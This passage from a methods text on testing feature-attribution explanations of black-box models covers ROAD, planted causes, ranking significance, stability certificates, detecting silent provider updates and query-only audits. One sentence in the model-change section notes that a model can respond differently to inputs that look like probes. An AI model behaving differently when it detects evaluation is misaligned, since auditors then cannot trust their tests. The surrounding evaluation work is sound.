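The fill relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so ROAD works only for images, as Park and colleagues note. ROAD also leaves some of the bias in place. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reports that blurring an attribution map, which adds no information about the model, still improved most ROAD scores. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* tested a wider range of models and datasets and found ROAD no more consistent than simple alternatives. Researchers who still use it treat it as one check among several. For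 example, *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) reports it alongside ordinary deletion and insertion tests, and describes it as reducing some distortions without eliminating them.

### Planting a cause

A researcher can also create a case in which part of the correct explanation is known. Suppose the model answers "tumour" 10% of the time when given a patient's letter, and 95% of the time after the researcher adds the sentence "A biopsy last week confirmed a tumour". If the model itself has not changed, the new sentence must have caused the increase. An explanation of the answer "tumour" for the longer letter should therefore rank that sentence first or close to first.

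Unlike deletion, this comparison uses two complete, natural letters, so the correct answer can't be an artifact of missingness bias. The attribution method still masks sentences, so the planted sentence tests whether its attributions are accurate despite that bias.

The test needs repeating with different letters and different positions for the planted sentence. In a letter of 20 sentences, a random ranking puts the planted sentence first 5% of the time. It would do so in at least three of ten letters only about 1% of the time, so three successes in ten are enough to show that a method does better than chance, but not that it is reliable.

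Two variations test for specific errors:

- **A sentence with no effect:** If "The clinic has a car park" doesn't change the answers when the researcher adds it, its score should be close to zero. A high score, like that of patch 3, points to noise or bias.
- **The same evidence twice:** Two sentences that both report the biopsy show whether a method can detect duplicated evidence, which leave-one-out misses.

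Earlier experiments also used planted causes. For example, Frye and colleagues used artificial outliers, and Liu, Yu and colleagues added harmful examples to prompts. With an open-weight model, a researcher can instead plant the cause during training, such as by adding a small mark to every image of one class. This tests whether a method can find a shortcut the model has learned, but the result may not carry over to a closed model.

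When a feature is planted in the input, the correct answer is known only for that feature. A method may find a blunt planted statement about a biopsy and still miss a subtle cue in the original letter, so finding planted features is necessary but not sufficient to show that a method works on ordinary inputs.

### Would the ranking survive another run?

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) tests whether a ranking based on randomly drawn masks is likely to match the one that unlimited sampling would give.

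Their procedure compares the first feature with all the others, then the second with all those below it, and stops at the first comparison that is not significant. Often the closest rival decides the result. At an error rate of 5%, the first place then holds if

$$\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}} > 1.96$$

where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the two highest estimated scores and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard errors. Suppose the scores are 0.30 and 0.25, each with a standard error of 0.03. The ratio is 1.18, so the order is uncertain. If the estimates stay the same, the researcher needs about 2.8 times as many samples.

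Sampling until an ordinary test succeeds would produce too many false results. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. One is to use a stricter test that remains valid however often the researcher checks it. The other is to discard the samples for the two features and re-estimate their scores from a larger set of new samples.

The procedure's error rate never exceeded the chosen limit in tests on neural networks for five tabular datasets, with 50 repeated explanations of each input. However, many rankings were too uncertain to pass. On a dataset of credit applicants, the test couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of inputs at the 5% level.

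The guarantee assumes that the estimated scores are unbiased, independent and roughly normal, with known variances. Kernel SHAP breaks the independence assumption slightly because it estimates all its scores from the same masks, but in the experiments its error rates also stayed within the limit. If a model gives different answers to the same input, the variances must include that variation. A researcher who stores one answer per mask and reuses it will underestimate the variances.

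Passing the test also doesn't make a ranking faithful, because "unbiased" here refers to the score the method would reach with unlimited samples, and that score includes any missingness bias. In the scan with drift, more queries would only make the researcher more certain that patch 3 ranks first.

### Certifying stability

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) show the model only the features that an explanation selected, then check whether its prediction stays the same when a few more are revealed. In one of their examples, a classifier recognised a loggerhead turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

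They define the stability rate $\tau_r$ as the share of all possible additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate it, a researcher draws $N$ of these additions at random, queries the model on each and counts how often the prediction stays the same. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

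For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, this requires 738 samples, whatever the number of features. Fewer are enough if the prediction never changes. In that case,

$$N \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)}$$

samples show with confidence $1-\delta$ that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the additions would change it. With 5% for both values, $N$ is 59.

Jin and colleagues call the second result a certificate of "hard" stability, but it allows exceptions. If an explanation selects five of a letter's 20 sentences, there are 576 ways to add up to three of the others, including adding none. After 59 successful samples, as many as 28 of the 576 could still change the prediction. Querying all 576 would show whether any of them do, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

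| Result | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The first $K$ ranks pass Goldwasser and Hooker's test at 5% | Under the test's assumptions, the procedure certifies a wrong rank at most 5% of the time | Whether masking distorts the scores |
| 738 samples for the stability rate | With at least 95% probability, the estimate is within 5 points of the true rate | Which additions change the prediction |
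| 59 samples without a change | With 95% confidence, at most 5% of the additions change the prediction | The remaining additions, and what happens if selected features are removed |

Both stability results rely only on predicted classes, so they are practical with a closed model that answers consistently. In tests on images, LIME and SHAP produced more stable explanations than gradient methods, and all did better than random selections. The differences were smaller on short texts.

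However, this definition of stability compares the masked inputs only with each other, not with the full input. If masking with black patches makes the model label every scan "healthy", an explanation of a "tumour" prediction can still be perfectly stable. A researcher should therefore first check that the selected features alone reproduce the original answer. Even with this check, if a model always answers "tumour", every explanation will be stable, including a random one.

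### Has the provider changed the model?

The previous two guarantees assume that every query reaches the same model. If the provider changes the model without announcing it, the change can look like the effect of a feature.

Suppose a researcher collects 800 answers to an intact letter, half of which are "tumour", and then hides each sentence in turn. If the provider changes the model before the masked queries begin and the share of "tumour" answers falls to 45%, every irrelevant sentence receives a score of 5 percentage points. Sending the intact and masked letters in random order prevents this, because the change then affects all of them about equally and mostly adds noise. Repeating the intact letter throughout the experiment can also reveal when its answers shifted.

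For a more general check, the researcher can store the model's answers to a fixed set of reference prompts and compare them with new answers later. Rauba and colleagues used a permutation test to compare masked prompts in 2025, and the same test can compare answers from different dates. With a single prompt, the test would detect only large shifts, so it helps to combine many prompts.

A researcher can test whether a model has changed between two dates by running the same 50 prompts on both, each with two possible answers that are about equally likely. For each prompt, the researcher divides the change in how often the model gives one of the answers by the standard error of that change, then squares the result and adds up all 50. With 40 answers per prompt on each date and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detects a change about 93% of the time if every prompt shifts by 10 percentage points,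 but only about a quarter of the time if every prompt shifts by 5. At 1,000 tokens per prompt, the input for one round costs about $4 on GPT-6.1 Sol.

Small changes are much easier to detect when an API offers log probabilities, because each query returns a number instead of a single random answer. A test that detects a change shows only that the outputs changed, and the cause could be new weights, a new hidden instruction or a software fault. If the test finds nothing, the model may still have changed in ways that are too small to detect or that affect only prompts outside the test set.

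There is a further limit that no set of reference prompts removes: a model can respond differently to inputs that look like probes.

### Are queries enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. A language model accepts too many inputs to test them all, so auditors who can only send queries may miss serious failures. Auditors can search for failures more efficiently with gradients, and can study and alter the steps between input and output if they have access to activations. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that a model's safety training has suppressed.

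Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents about the model's training data, development and internal tests, which can help them decide where to look. Companies have good reasons to protect their models' weights, but Casper and colleagues think that technical, physical and legal safeguards can make deeper access reasonably safe. For example, a provider could let auditors run white-box tools on its own servers, or admit them to a secure site. Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, since a clean result is weaker evidence when limited access made the test less thorough.

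Random queries cannot prove that a model never does something. If 3,000 random queries produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only for inputs drawn in the same way. A rare phrase that always causes a failure may never appear in the queries.

Queries can be enough to answer narrower questions. A researcher who wants to know whether a hiring model responds to applicants' names can change only the names in a set of realistic applications and compare the answers. The comparison gives direct evidence about the service people use, including the effects of any filters or hidden instructions around the model, which the weights alone wouldn't show. A single repeatable failure can also disprove a provider's claim that its model never fails in that way.

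Queries can test an explanation's claims about how inputs affect outputs, such as the claim that removing a given sentence lowers the share of "tumour" answers by 30 points. They can't show which internal steps produced the change, because two networks could return identical outputs for every possible input and still compute them differently. If faithfulness means accuracy about a model's reasoning, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, black-box tests can rule out some explanations but can't fully confirm any.

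In their 2026 proposal for external evaluations, Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access: black-box access with minimal information about the model, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. They focus on dangerous capabilities, but the levels would also help with attribution. With grey-box access, log probabilities could replace hundreds of repeated answers. With white-box access, researchers could mask attention instead of inserting placeholders, and check whether an explanation made through the API still holds.
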